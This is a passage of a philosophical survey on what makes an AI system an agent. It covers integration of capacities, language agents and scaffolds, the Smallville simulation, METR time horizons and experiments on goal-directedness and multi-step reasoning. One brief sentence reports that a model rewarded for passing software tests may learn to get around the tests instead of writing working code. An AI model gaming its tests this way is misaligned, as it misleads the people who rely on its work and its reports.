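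This verdict is hard to accept. Butlin says that a reinforcement learner is still an agent after its training ends, even if it can no longer learn. The original and the copy could then go through exactly the same steps from now on and differ only in their history. Similarly, he thinks that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. But if the replica made breakfast, most people would say that it had done something.

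Butlin also concluded in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word were not agents, because their outputs during training had no effect on their later inputs. But developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks, in which each step affects what the model reads next. By Butlin's criterion, this training can produce an agent.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further and argues that systems which search forward with a model of their environment can act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts. Dung objects that this describes only goal-directed control. The motor areas of a person's brain may also calculate the outcomes of possible movements, but she can't reflect on those calculations, and they don't seem to be her reasons.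 Dung thinks reasons must belong to the whole system, not just to one of its parts. This resembles the ownership claim in the integration objection, except that Dung explains ownership mainly by the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

### Agency as modelling outcomes

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, looks for a single essential property that makes something an agent. He calls such a property super-explanatory. The number of protons in a gold atom, for instance, explains much of what pieces of gold have in common. His candidate for agency is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, that is, to represent what would happen if one acted in different ways. He intends the definition to cover natural and artificial agents.

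Davoody Beni's condition seems to classify some systems differently from Butlin's. A simple Q-learner has a score for each action but no representation of where the action leads, so it apparently fails Davoody Beni's condition although it meets Butlin's. A language model that could accurately predict the effects of each possible message might meet Davoody Beni's condition. Butlin regards such predictions as an important step towards agency, but not as sufficient for it.

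The definition also needs to specify how the model is connected to action. A flight simulator can calculate what a plane would do if the pilot pulled back the stick, but it doesn't fly. Davoody Beni can reply that these are not the simulator's own actions, but then he needs to explain what makes an action a system's own, which is much of what a theory of agency should explain. The most natural answer is that the model must help determine what the system does, which would make integration part of the definition. This would exclude the delivery robot's planner when it is calculating routes on a workbench, and it might include the connected robot.

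A system could model outcomes without preferring any of them. A person who knew what each of her options would lead to, but didn't care which of them happened, would have no reason to choose. An abstract quoted in *Refinement of active inference agency ontology*, a forum post, first describes agents that model the consequences of their actions, and then separately describes agents driven by a preferred goal. Facal reports a similar point by Clémence Bergerot, who studies agency and reinforcement learning. She discussed empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its environment, and argued that it shifts attention from an agent's goals to control itself.

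### Which agency for which question?

The philosopher Jeff Sebo thinks looking for one threshold for agency is a mistake. At the 2026 symposium that Facal describes, he distinguished three levels. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment, and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency, which he associates mostly with adult humans, adds the ability to assess oneself and revise one's beliefs and desires in light of reasons. In *Agency and Moral Status* (2017), Sebo had already distinguished perceptual from propositional agency, and argued that many nonhuman animals have the perceptual kind while many humans have both. He advises asking which capacities matter for the question at hand, rather than whether AI systems are "really" agents.

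Accounts without an integration condition are useful for legal questions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) separates legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties through one's actions, from moral agency. A corporation can make a contract in its own name, but a newborn can't, even though she has legal rights. A company whose departments constantly undermine each other still owes its debts, so how well they are integrated may matter a great deal to a philosopher asking whether the company is a single agent, but very little to a court.

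The choice of threshold matters more for moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. On the dominant view, this requires sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but some philosophers think a form of agency could be enough without it. If minimal agency were enough, bacteria would have moral status, and perhaps a chess program would too, since Dung lists it as minimally goal-directed. Dung rejects the idea that minimal agency is enough, because a system can seek a state without that state mattering to it in a morally relevant way.

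Adding the ability to plan doesn't solve this problem. Shutting down a system with long-term plans could frustrate more of its interests, and the frustration of such plans may be part of what makes death bad. But this matters only if the system's interests already count morally. Dung discusses a more promising proposal by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, that a being's interests may count if it can reflect on and endorse them. By endorsing an interest, the being comes to care about it.

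In "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues describe two routes by which an AI system could have moral status, consciousness and robust agency. Robust agency goes beyond minimal agency and involves pursuing goals through states and processes such as beliefs, desires, planning and reflection. They argue that there is a realistic possibility that robust agency is enough for moral status and that some near-future AI systems will have it, but they don't claim to know either. They don't say that robust agency is necessary for moral status, so a baby who can't yet reflect on her desires can have moral status because she is sentient.

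Someone who accepts the agency route still has to decide what kind of agency it requires. If intentional agency is enough, many animals qualify whether or not they are sentient, and an AI system with fairly stable beliefs and goals might too. If rational agency is required, a dog can't qualify this way, but an AI system that could assess and revise its goals might. Someone who thinks that only sentience matters doesn't have to make this choice.

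Integration matters more for more demanding kinds of agency. A simple system with one goal needs only a connection between what it registers and what it does. An intentional agent's beliefs and desires have to work together to produce its actions. A rational agent also has to be able to examine the goals that actually move it and change them if it finds good reasons to. Suppose a language model writes a thoughtful page about why it values honesty, but the processes that produce the page have no connection to those that determine whether it tells users the truth. The page wouldn't show that the system had reflected on its own goals, so it would give us no reason to think that the system had moral status based on this kind of agency.

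## How capacities are joined in current AI systems

The processes that write a page about honesty may or may not also govern what an AI system tells its users, depending on how engineers have joined its parts. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. By itself it can't look anything up, keep notes for tomorrow or buy a ticket. Engineers add these abilities by running the model inside a program, called a scaffold, that repeatedly passes it observations, stores its memory and carries out its commands. They call the result a language agent, though it may not be an agent in the philosophers' sense.

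### One task, step by step

In Chai and Railton's example, a user asks an AI agent to find and buy a cinema ticket for a particular evening. Without further prompting, the agent checks schedules and reviews, considers what the user has liked before, and buys the ticket. To extend their example, suppose the user, Omar, is taking his mother on Friday, and months ago he told the same agent that she can't manage stairs. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the cycle such a system goes through.

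The scaffold first assembles the context, the text the model works from at a given moment. It puts Omar's request next to a description of the available tools. This joins what he wants with what the system can do, because the model processes both together. The model receives only this text. If Omar sounded worried when he dictated the request, the transcript doesn't show it.

Next, the scaffold searches a store of notes from earlier conversations and copies the most relevant ones into the context. This search connects earlier conversations to the current one, and any note it doesn't select is unavailable for the time being. A search for "cinema" and "Friday" might return the note that Omar likes thrillers but miss the note about stairs, which contains neither word. The system would then be like Elga and Rayo's Jack, who knew who lived in apartment 23-H but couldn't recall it when given the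 apartment number.

The model then writes a plan to find the thrillers showing on Friday, compare the reviews, and book two seats. At this step the capacities are joined inside the network, where anything in the context can influence any part of the plan. If the context includes the note about stairs, it can change the choice of cinema even though no programmer wrote a rule about stairs. But the scaffold usually receives only the words of the plan. If the model was almost as likely to choose another cinema, the scaffold can't use that information unless the model writes it down.

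To carry out the plan, the model produces a command in a fixed format, and the scaffold checks it and sends it to a booking service. This joins the plan to the world, but only as far as the format allows. If the booking form has fields for film, time and number of seats but not for step-free access, a plan that includes step-free access can still end in a booking without it.

The service then returns two seat numbers and a price, and the scaffold adds them to the context so that the result of one action can guide the next. The model can now look up whether row M has steps, but it can't respond to anything the service left out. The cycle continues until the model gives a final answer or the scaffold's stopping rule ends it. If the scaffold then saves only the note "booked two seats for Friday", later runs will have no other record of the booking.

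When the search works, this system meets the same weak condition as the connected delivery robot. The scaffold transfers information between parts of the system, as the engineer did when she typed the camera's output into the robot's planner. Unlike the engineer, the scaffold is itself part of the system, and it can transfer the information without understanding anything about cinemas.

### The village of Smallville

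Joon Sung Park and colleagues built the best-known early language agents in 2023. Their work is now mainly of historical interest, because it used a version of GPT-3.5, but later debates about AI agency still rely on it. The agents are characters in a simulated village called Smallville. Each starts with a paragraph about its job, relationships and traits. John Lin, for example, is a patient and kind pharmacist who loves his family. The program adds whatever a character observes to its "memory stream", a growing list of sentences, and works on the list in several ways:

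- *Retrieval*: the language model scores memories for importance, and the program selects those that bear on the current situation.
- *Reflection*: a few times in each simulated day, the model draws general conclusions from recent memories. A character who has spent the day on music may conclude that he likes music.
- *Planning*: the model writes a plan for the day from a summary of the character and of the previous day, and revises it if something happens.

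Reflections and plans go back into the memory stream, where they can influence later reflections and plans. When Park and colleagues gave Isabella Rodriguez the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party, she invited nine other characters, and three of those invited more. The characters who accepted changed their plans for the day.

Park and colleagues also ran versions with some of the parts removed. As van Lier and Muñoz-Gil report, the characters became less believable when they couldn't reflect, when they couldn't plan, and when they could do neither. This shows that the parts contributed to the effect, but not how much joining them mattered, because removing the planner also removes its connections. To test the connections separately, a researcher would have to leave the planner running and stop its plans from reaching the character's behaviour. Believability is also a poor measure of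 agency. Park and colleagues compared their characters to animated Disney characters and denied that the characters' behaviour implied genuine agency.

Some of the characters retrieved the wrong memory or only part of the right one, and some described events that had never happened. Others embellished what they knew with facts the language model had learned in training. For instance, a character might describe a new neighbour using facts about a famous person with the same name. A language agent therefore has two sources of information, its notes and its training, and nothing guarantees that it will use the right one.

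### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* names the boundary between model and scaffold after Descartes' division between mind and body, though the paper makes no claim about minds. The model is a network that learned mainly by predicting text that people had written. The scaffold is ordinary software that determines which tools exist, what goes into memory, and when to retry or stop. Everything that passes between them must be text or a formatted command.

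In a brain, by contrast, the parts that predict are not separate from the parts that move muscles, store memories and process sensations. Someone walking on ice corrects a slip before she could describe it. Her tiredness, her alertness and the signals from her legs constantly affect what she does without her having to put them into words first. In a language agent, a designer has to work out which quantities of this kind matter and how to write them down.

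*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls one result wrapper sensitivity, meaning that the same model can be reliable or erratic depending on the wording of its prompts, the format of its notes, and the rules for retrying. This is a real counterpart to the delivery robot example, because an engineer can make the system much better or worse by changing only how the model and tools exchange information. A model may also seem less capable than it is until someone makes a small repair to the scaffold.

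The text channel carries the model's explanations as well as its commands, and an explanation may be plausible but have little to do with what produced the command. So an observer who reads a sensible plan and then sees a sensible action can't be sure that the plan led to the action.

Integrated agents, at the other end of the range, learn perception, memory and control together. MuZero and Dreamer, two systems trained by reinforcement learning, build an internal model of their surroundings that represents what matters for choosing an action. Some robots use a single network to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. If a cup starts to slip, the image can change the robot's grip without any part of the system producing the sentence "the cup is slipping". But these systems need a lot of data and engineering, and they are less common than language agents. They are also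 harder to supervise, because a person can read or block fewer of their decisions.

A narrow channel can still allow integration if it carries what the task requires and does so in time. The delivery robot's planner needed only two facts, which fit in one short sentence. BT, the patient with about a centimetre of corpus callosum left, showed no disconnection on any test. Even in an intact nervous system, spinal circuits control the muscles without information about where the animal is going. Text is adequate for booking a cinema, but wholly inadequate for keeping one's balance on ice.

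Text is much slower than the signals that steady a robot's grip, but those signals may be useless for anything except gripping. Text notes in the context can combine with each other and with anything else there, so a remark about stairs, a floor plan and a bus timetable can all bear on one decision. Stich thought that beliefs differ from the states behind depth perception partly because beliefs can combine so freely.

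### Training on long tasks, and working in groups

Engineers can join the same basic parts in several ways:

| System | What joins its capacities | What it carries from step to step | Where the joining can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | Calculations inside the network | The text so far | It has no store of notes, and it affects the world only if someone acts on its text |
| Language agent | The network, and a scaffold that fetches notes and runs tools | The text that the scaffold keeps | The search misses a note, or a tool has no field for a condition |
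| Language agent trained by reinforcement on long tasks | The same parts, with learned habits of searching, checking and stopping | The same text, but the model has practised using it | The habits suit the training tasks and their rewards |
| Group of language agents | Messages, shared files and a division of labour | Whatever the members write to one another | One member doesn't pass on what another needs |

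Reinforcement learning on long tasks, which can produce an agent by Butlin's criterion, can move decisions from the scaffold into the model without changing the channel between them. A scaffold might contain a rule to repeat a failed search three times and then give up. A model that has practised thousands of searches can learn when another attempt is worthwhile, which makes the rule unnecessary. It can also learn to choose tools, recover from errors and decide what to write down. The system then coordinates its own capacities instead of relying on a programmer's rules. This brings it closer to Bianchi's executive system, though the model still depends on the scaffold to run its tools.

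An AI model's memory, planning and tool use can work together very well for a purpose that nobody intended. Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so a model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to get around the tests instead of writing a program that works.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that a system made of fairly simple agents can have a kind of agency of its own. They define "functional agency" as the ability to produce actions directed at an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it can't adapt. If someone swapped its heating and cooling wires, it would keep cooling a cold room. They rate language models low on representing outcomes because the models have learned which responses go with which prompts, not what would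 happen if they intervened.

They think interaction can make up for such limits. Suppose one language agent writes a program, another runs it, and a third compares the results with the customer's request. The group might discover which line causes a fault by testing changes, even if no member could have found it alone. Hyman would call this ability a non-aggregative power, like a university's power to award degrees.

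But a group has gaps between its members as well as within them. If the agent that runs the program sees a warning and doesn't report it, the agent that writes the program is in the same position as the delivery planner without its camera. Chai and Railton point out that groups can also produce effects that tests of each agent alone don't reveal, so the members' scores are weak evidence about the group. On List and Pettit's account, a group agent needs a way to keep its joint judgements consistent, and exchanging messages doesn't provide one.

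### Do the notes amount to beliefs?

On the standard theory of action, even a system whose capacities are well connected acts intentionally only if it has something like beliefs and desires. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents have both. They suggest that a character in Smallville believes something if its memory stream contains a sentence expressing that belief, and desires something if its memory stream contains a sentence describing it as the character's desire.

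They defend this with several theories of belief. On one, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Isabella's behaviour fits this theory, since she invited guests, asked them which activities they would like, and used their answers. Dennett's view gives the same result, because it would be hard to make sense of her conversations without mentioning the party. Other theories do not support the claim. If desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, a system without feelings has no desires. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel counts feelings among the dispositions that make up a belief, so on his view a system with only the other dispositions would be a borderline believer.

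This argument depends on integration, because being stored in a file isn't enough to make a sentence a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agree that the sentences get their roles from how the program uses them. If the search never finds the note about Omar's mother, the system isn't disposed to act on it, so on their own theories the system doesn't believe that she can't manage stairs. If the search finds the note only in some situations, the system believes it only in those situations.

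There is less evidence to draw on when a model has no scaffold. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models have robust internal representations but leaves open whether they have robust dispositions to act. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats our habit of attributing mental states to models as some evidence that they know, believe and want things, provided we understand these states in an undemanding way. It recommends more caution about consciousness.

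The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denies that language models have any of these states. At the 2026 symposium that Facal describes, she argued that the models reproduce patterns in linguistic data, and that behaving like an agent doesn't show that a system has what makes agency possible. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that the models' sentences have no meaning. Whether "a bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or sports equipment depends on what the speaker intends. They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else, and a speaker's intentions help determine which conventions apply. They conclude that if a model has no intentions, the meaning of its words is undetermined, although people can still learn true things from them.

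If this is right, the note about the stairs doesn't state anything, and the plan to book two seats isn't really a plan. But the system's parts would still be joined. The note changes which cinema the system books whether or not it means anything, just as a thermometer's signal moves a switch. So the argument casts doubt on the claim that language agents act intentionally, but not on the claim that they act in the simpler way that a spider may.

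A defender of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could also say that a system's behaviour gives its notes meaning. If a note that a bat is stuck in the window leads a language agent to call a wildlife rescue service, that is some reason to think the note is about an animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the system makes the call only because such sentences often precede advice about animals in its training data. This reply would be weaker if the system had learned from the results of its own calls, because the link between the note and the rescue service would no longer come only from text.

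Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that current systems are not yet agents but that engineers could build agents from them. They say the characters in Smallville fit their model within the simulation, because each has its own history that influences its goals. Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues built in 2023, can act in the real world. It uses GPT-4 to search the web, read equipment manuals, run code and operate laboratory devices, but it has no lasting history because it clears its memory after each experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose combining the two designs and letting the system learn to use new tools or write its own.

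They expected such systems to appear soon. Chai and Railton now report that most modern AI agents have components for planning, memory, tool use and continual adaptation, and that researchers increasingly study how to integrate them. This makes it harder to argue that a missing component keeps current systems from being agents. It does not affect van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's other objection, that people still prescribe what the systems do and learn.

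Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. Their profile of an agent covers representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They say these capacities form a connected "functional kind", meaning that together they enable a system to work in a coordinated way. Expectation already involves some integration, because they define it as combining representations with goals to give each available action an expected value. They attribute some agency to a sponge larva that swims towards the light and to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. On this view, there needn't be a point at which a language agent becomes an agent, since it can have a fuller profile than the vacuum cleaner.

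Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which language models don't do. They regard much of what developers call agentic AI as a façade.

### What long tasks show

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. In June, it published an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol but said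 the result was not robust.

Success on long tasks is good evidence that a system's capacities work together. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, and never corrects a mistake will succeed on about 37% of its attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). To succeed half the time, it must either get each step right about 99.3% of the time or find and correct some of its mistakes. It can correct a mistake only if the results of its actions reach the planner and affect what it does next.

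The figures are weaker evidence of persistence because they measure how long tasks take people, and a model may finish in minutes what would take a person a day. Persistence alone wouldn't prove much about agency either, since a program can calculate digits of pi for a month without anyone thinking it is an agent.

Success on a long task also doesn't show what keeps the system to its aim. The model may do this itself, or the scaffold may repeat the instructions at every step. In Bratman's example, Nadia keeps to her decision even when her mood changes. A test with one assigned goal and no competing attractions can't show whether a system would do the same, or whether it has the stable priorities that Shea requires.

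### Which unit would be the agent?

METR lists its results by model, but a model completes these tasks only with a scaffold and tools, so it is unclear which of these would be the agent. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that we can't attribute agency to something unless we can distinguish it from its surroundings and recognise it again later. They think language agents make both difficult. The model keeps no record between calls, it can answer the same prompt differently, and small changes of wording can greatly change its output. It also receives everything as text. They don't think a store of notes solves the problem, because the notes are just more text for an unchanged model.

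That is a strong objection to identifying the agent with the model, but a weaker one to identifying it with the whole system, which includes the notes and changes when they do. Variation between answers isn't decisive, since people also answer the same question differently on different days. Perrier and Bennett reply that a human being persists however others describe her, while a new description can change what a language agent is. For example, if someone rewrote John Lin's opening paragraph to make him a cruel musician, it would be hard to say how much of the original John Lin remained.

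The most stable candidate for the agent is the weights, the numbers that training fixes in the network. They store the model's skills, but they do nothing until someone runs them, and in an ordinary language agent, Omar's conversation doesn't change them. The cinema may also be using the same weights to set its prices. If the weights were the agent, a single agent would be working for both the buyer and the seller, and neither side of it would have access to what the other knew.

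A single run, from the request to the final answer, is much better integrated, since its observations, notes and plans can all be in one context. A run may be short, but Henry Molaison could do crosswords despite severe amnesia, which suggests that acting doesn't require a long history. It is harder to say where a run ends. When the context is full, the scaffold may replace it with a summary and continue. An engineer can also copy a half-finished run, and if the two copies then book tickets for different films, there is equal reason to regard each as carrying out the original plan.

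Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need a larger unit than the model, because the sentences they count as beliefs are in files outside it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also need one, because they require an individual history. If integration determines which unit is the agent, the whole scaffolded system is the best candidate, since it is the smallest thing that retains the information about Omar's mother, chooses a cinema and makes the booking. Its boundary is vague, but the notes seem to belong to it and the cinema's booking service doesn't, because the service works the same way for every customer.

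Perrier and Bennett describe a harder case, in which two language agents share a model and part of a memory store. There may be no definite answer to how many agents there are. Some philosophers think the same about split-brain patients, but it doesn't follow that nobody is acting. An engineer can also replace the model with a newer one and keep the memory store. In this respect a language agent may be more like an institution than an animal, since a university survives the replacement of all its staff, but a person would not survive the replacement of her brain, even if her diary were kept.

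Users often mean instead the character they are talking to, which has its own name and manner. This persona is distinct from the model, since one model wrote the words of everyone in Smallville, and the same persona can continue through many runs. It can also be a good guide to what the system will do. But a character in a novel can have a stable personality too, and she doesn't act, because the novelist does all the writing. Isabella is different in that the description of her goals helped produce the invitations, though only because the scaffold gave that description to the model and carried out what the model wrote. So a persona seems to be a part of the scaffolded system that keeps the system's aims steady, not another agent inside it.

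Chai and Railton allow that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. The village as a whole didn't hold the Valentine's Day party, because Isabella organised it and the other characters responded to her invitations separately. The group that writes, runs and checks a program is more plausibly an agent, because it has a joint task that no member performs alone and each member's results change what the others do. If its members are also agents, there are agents at two levels, as in a company.

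## Experiments on whether AI systems join their capacities

We can test whether an AI system's capacities work together, whichever part of the system we call the agent. An experimenter tests each capacity alone, predicts how well the system would do on a larger task if it used all of them fully, and then gives it that task. If the system does worse than predicted, either the parts are not working together properly, as in a delivery robot with a loose cable, or the prediction was too high.

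### Building towers from blocks

The most direct experiment of this kind is Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues' *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They define goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", so they measure how much of its ability a model uses on a task rather than how good it is at the task.

The models worked in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. They wrote commands, such as to measure a block or stack it on another, and a program returned the result. Each measurement contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, but the models could repeat measurements without limit. For an 8 cm block, averaging sixteen measurements reduces the typical error from about 0.8 cm to about 0.2 cm (0.8/√16).

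| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower it can from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best one |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite distractions and commands that sometimes go wrong | The same three skills, and building a given arrangement |
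| Combined | Do all of this with blocks of unknown height | All five skills |

Each model's score on a task is a ratio:

GD = (*R*actual − *R*random) / (*R*full − *R*random)

Here *R*actual is the model's average result, *R*random is the average result of choosing at random, and *R*full is the predicted result if the model used its skills fully. To find *R*full for the first task, Everitt and colleagues took the errors the model made when its only task was to estimate heights. They added one of these errors to the true height of each block, picked the two blocks that then looked tallest, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times.

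As an illustration, suppose that two blocks chosen at random from a set of four make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make one of 17 cm. If a model's skill at measuring should give it an average of 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm, its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. Another model is so bad at measuring that its predicted average is only 16 cm, and its towers do average 16 cm. It scores 1, even though its towers are lower, because it made full use of its measuring skill.

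Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and seemed to fall slightly short only on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built its towers without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement.

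Conversation length can't fully explain why the models did worse on the larger tasks. Those tasks produced longer conversations, which language models often handle badly, so Everitt and colleagues tested the effect of length by taking the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves.

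These results bear on integration as control by the whole. One job of Bianchi's executive system is to activate the abilities that a task needs, and here the larger task didn't fully activate an ability that the model had. But Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model that stopped measuring for this reason would be balancing one aim against another, as Shea expects an agent to do. Its low score would then reflect its priorities, and its capacities could still be well connected. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the predicted level.

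*GDM paper*, a forum post about the experiment, gives scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and above 70% for GPT-4. It concludes that the test is already too easy to show whether later models are more goal-directed. That seems right, and all eight models tested are now old. The post also notes that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks.

### Measuring goals from outside and inside

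Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure in 2024 that needs no subtasks. It turns Dennett's test into a calculation, by asking how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we suppose that it has a certain goal. Take a single choice between *n* options, and let *U*(*a*) be how well option *a* serves the supposed goal. The observer predicts that the system will choose *a* with probability

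*p*β(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ*b* exp(β*U*(*b*))

The number β says how strongly the system favours better options. If β is 0, the observer expects a random choice. The system's score is

max over β of E[log₂ *p*β(*a*) − log₂(1/*n*)]

where E is the average over the choices that the system actually makes. In words, the observer picks the β that predicts best and then counts how many bits she gains over assuming that the choice is random.

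Suppose one of four boxes contains a prize. A system that always opens the right box scores 2 bits, the maximum for four options. A system that opens the right box half the time, and splits its wrong choices evenly among the other three, scores about 0.21 bits. One that chooses at random scores 0.

A score of 0 could mean that the system can't tell which box has the prize, or that it can tell but doesn't use this information. Everitt worked on both measures, and he and his colleagues criticise earlier approaches on these grounds, since they often equate goal-directedness with performance. A thermostat that always switches the right way would get the maximum score for two options. MacDermott's measure therefore requires only the weak integration that Dennett's account assumes, and a system with hardly any capacities to join can meet that requirement.

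Looking inside a system can help distinguish between the explanations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in simulated mazes. The model saw the whole maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

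In some mazes, the model needed a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. This suggests a weakness in inhibition, one of the executive system's functions. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, ascribes agency to a system to the extent that it adapts robustly across general environments to achieve coherent goals. By that standard, the model's performance in the rotated mazes is evidence for its agency, while its moves towards the useless key are evidence against it.

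Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. Some of its wrong moves may therefore have been sensible given an inaccurate map. An observer who compared those moves only with the real maze would mistake poor perception for a failure to pursue the goal. However, the model may not use the information a probe finds when it chooses a move.

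### Knowing both halves of an answer

A simpler experiment tests whether a model can combine two facts. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. When a model could answer both halves separately (the birth year and that year's winner), it still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. Press and colleagues called this share the compositionality gap, and found that it did not shrink in larger models.

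Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found a gap in newer models too. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons at length before it answers.

These experiments bear on what Stich called inferential integration, which belongs to the consistency reading. A model that can name Hamlet's country and the capital of Denmark, but not the capital of Hamlet's country, has two pieces of information that it doesn't combine when it should. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports this kind of error in three small models. They answered 19 or 20 of 20 questions about single facts but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions, and they often stopped halfway and answered "Denmark".

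*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests larger models on 967 four-step multiple-choice questions, each with four options. One question asks which political party in the country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968. That number is how many three-member committees can be formed from seven people. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, the number is 35, and the answer is Fine Gael. Gu and colleagues also asked about each step separately, giving the model the correct answers to the earlier ones.

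In one study, models that had to answer immediately got only about 60% of the full questions right, even when they had answered all four steps correctly on their own. Letting the models write out their reasoning raised their accuracy by 21.9 percentage points.

We can use their figures to calculate a rough version of Everitt's ratio. If we assume that a model's chances of getting the four steps right are independent, and that after any mistake it guesses among the four options with a 25% chance of being right, its predicted score is *P* + (1 − *P*)/4, where *P* is the product of its scores on the separate steps.

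| Model | How it answers | Predicted from the steps | Actual score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | At once | 56% | 49% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | With written reasoning | 75% | 71% | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | At once | 61% | 55% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With written reasoning | 75% | 73% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | At once | 58% | 45% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | With written reasoning | 74% | 73% | 0.97 |

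The predictions and ratios are only calculations from the published scores, and their assumptions could be wrong in either direction. If a model tends to make several mistakes on the same question, it gets all four steps right more often than the product suggests, and the true ratio is lower. If a mistake leads it to a tempting wrong option, it does worse than guessing, and the true ratio is higher. But the pattern is the same for all three models. With written reasoning, most of the remaining errors come from the individual steps rather than from joining them. The last step is the hardest even when tested separately, and GPT-5.4 gets it right only 66% of the time when it answers immediately.

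Written reasoning probably helps because it puts intermediate answers into the text, where every later step can use them. In this respect the models resemble DDC, the split-brain patient who could combine information from his two sides when he had to proceed one step at a time. The model does the writing itself, whereas the delivery robot needed an engineer to type the camera's output into its planner. A language model that can combine its information only by writing it down still combines it, though more slowly.

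In *VAKRA* (2026), models had to use the result of one tool to decide which tool to call next, and every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half its accuracy as the chains of tool calls got longer. The drop may not reflect a failure to join capacities, because a longer chain gives a system more chances to make a mistake even if its steps are perfectly connected. We would need the accuracy of each step to tell. Stronger evidence of such a failure comes from questions that were unanswerable because of an accompanying rule about tool use. Claude Opus 4.7 handled only 2.4% of these correctly. It seems to have failed to recognise what the rule implied for the question, and gave an answer anyway.

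### Why a model can know two facts and not combine them

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model from scratch, so they knew everything it had learned. They invented a set of entities and relations, taught the model all the single facts, and gave it questions that combined some of them, each leading from a first entity through a middle one to an answer.

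The model eventually answered new combined questions correctly if the second fact came from the set it had practised combining, even when the first fact did not. If the second fact came from outside that set, the model performed near chance, although it could state the fact when asked directly.

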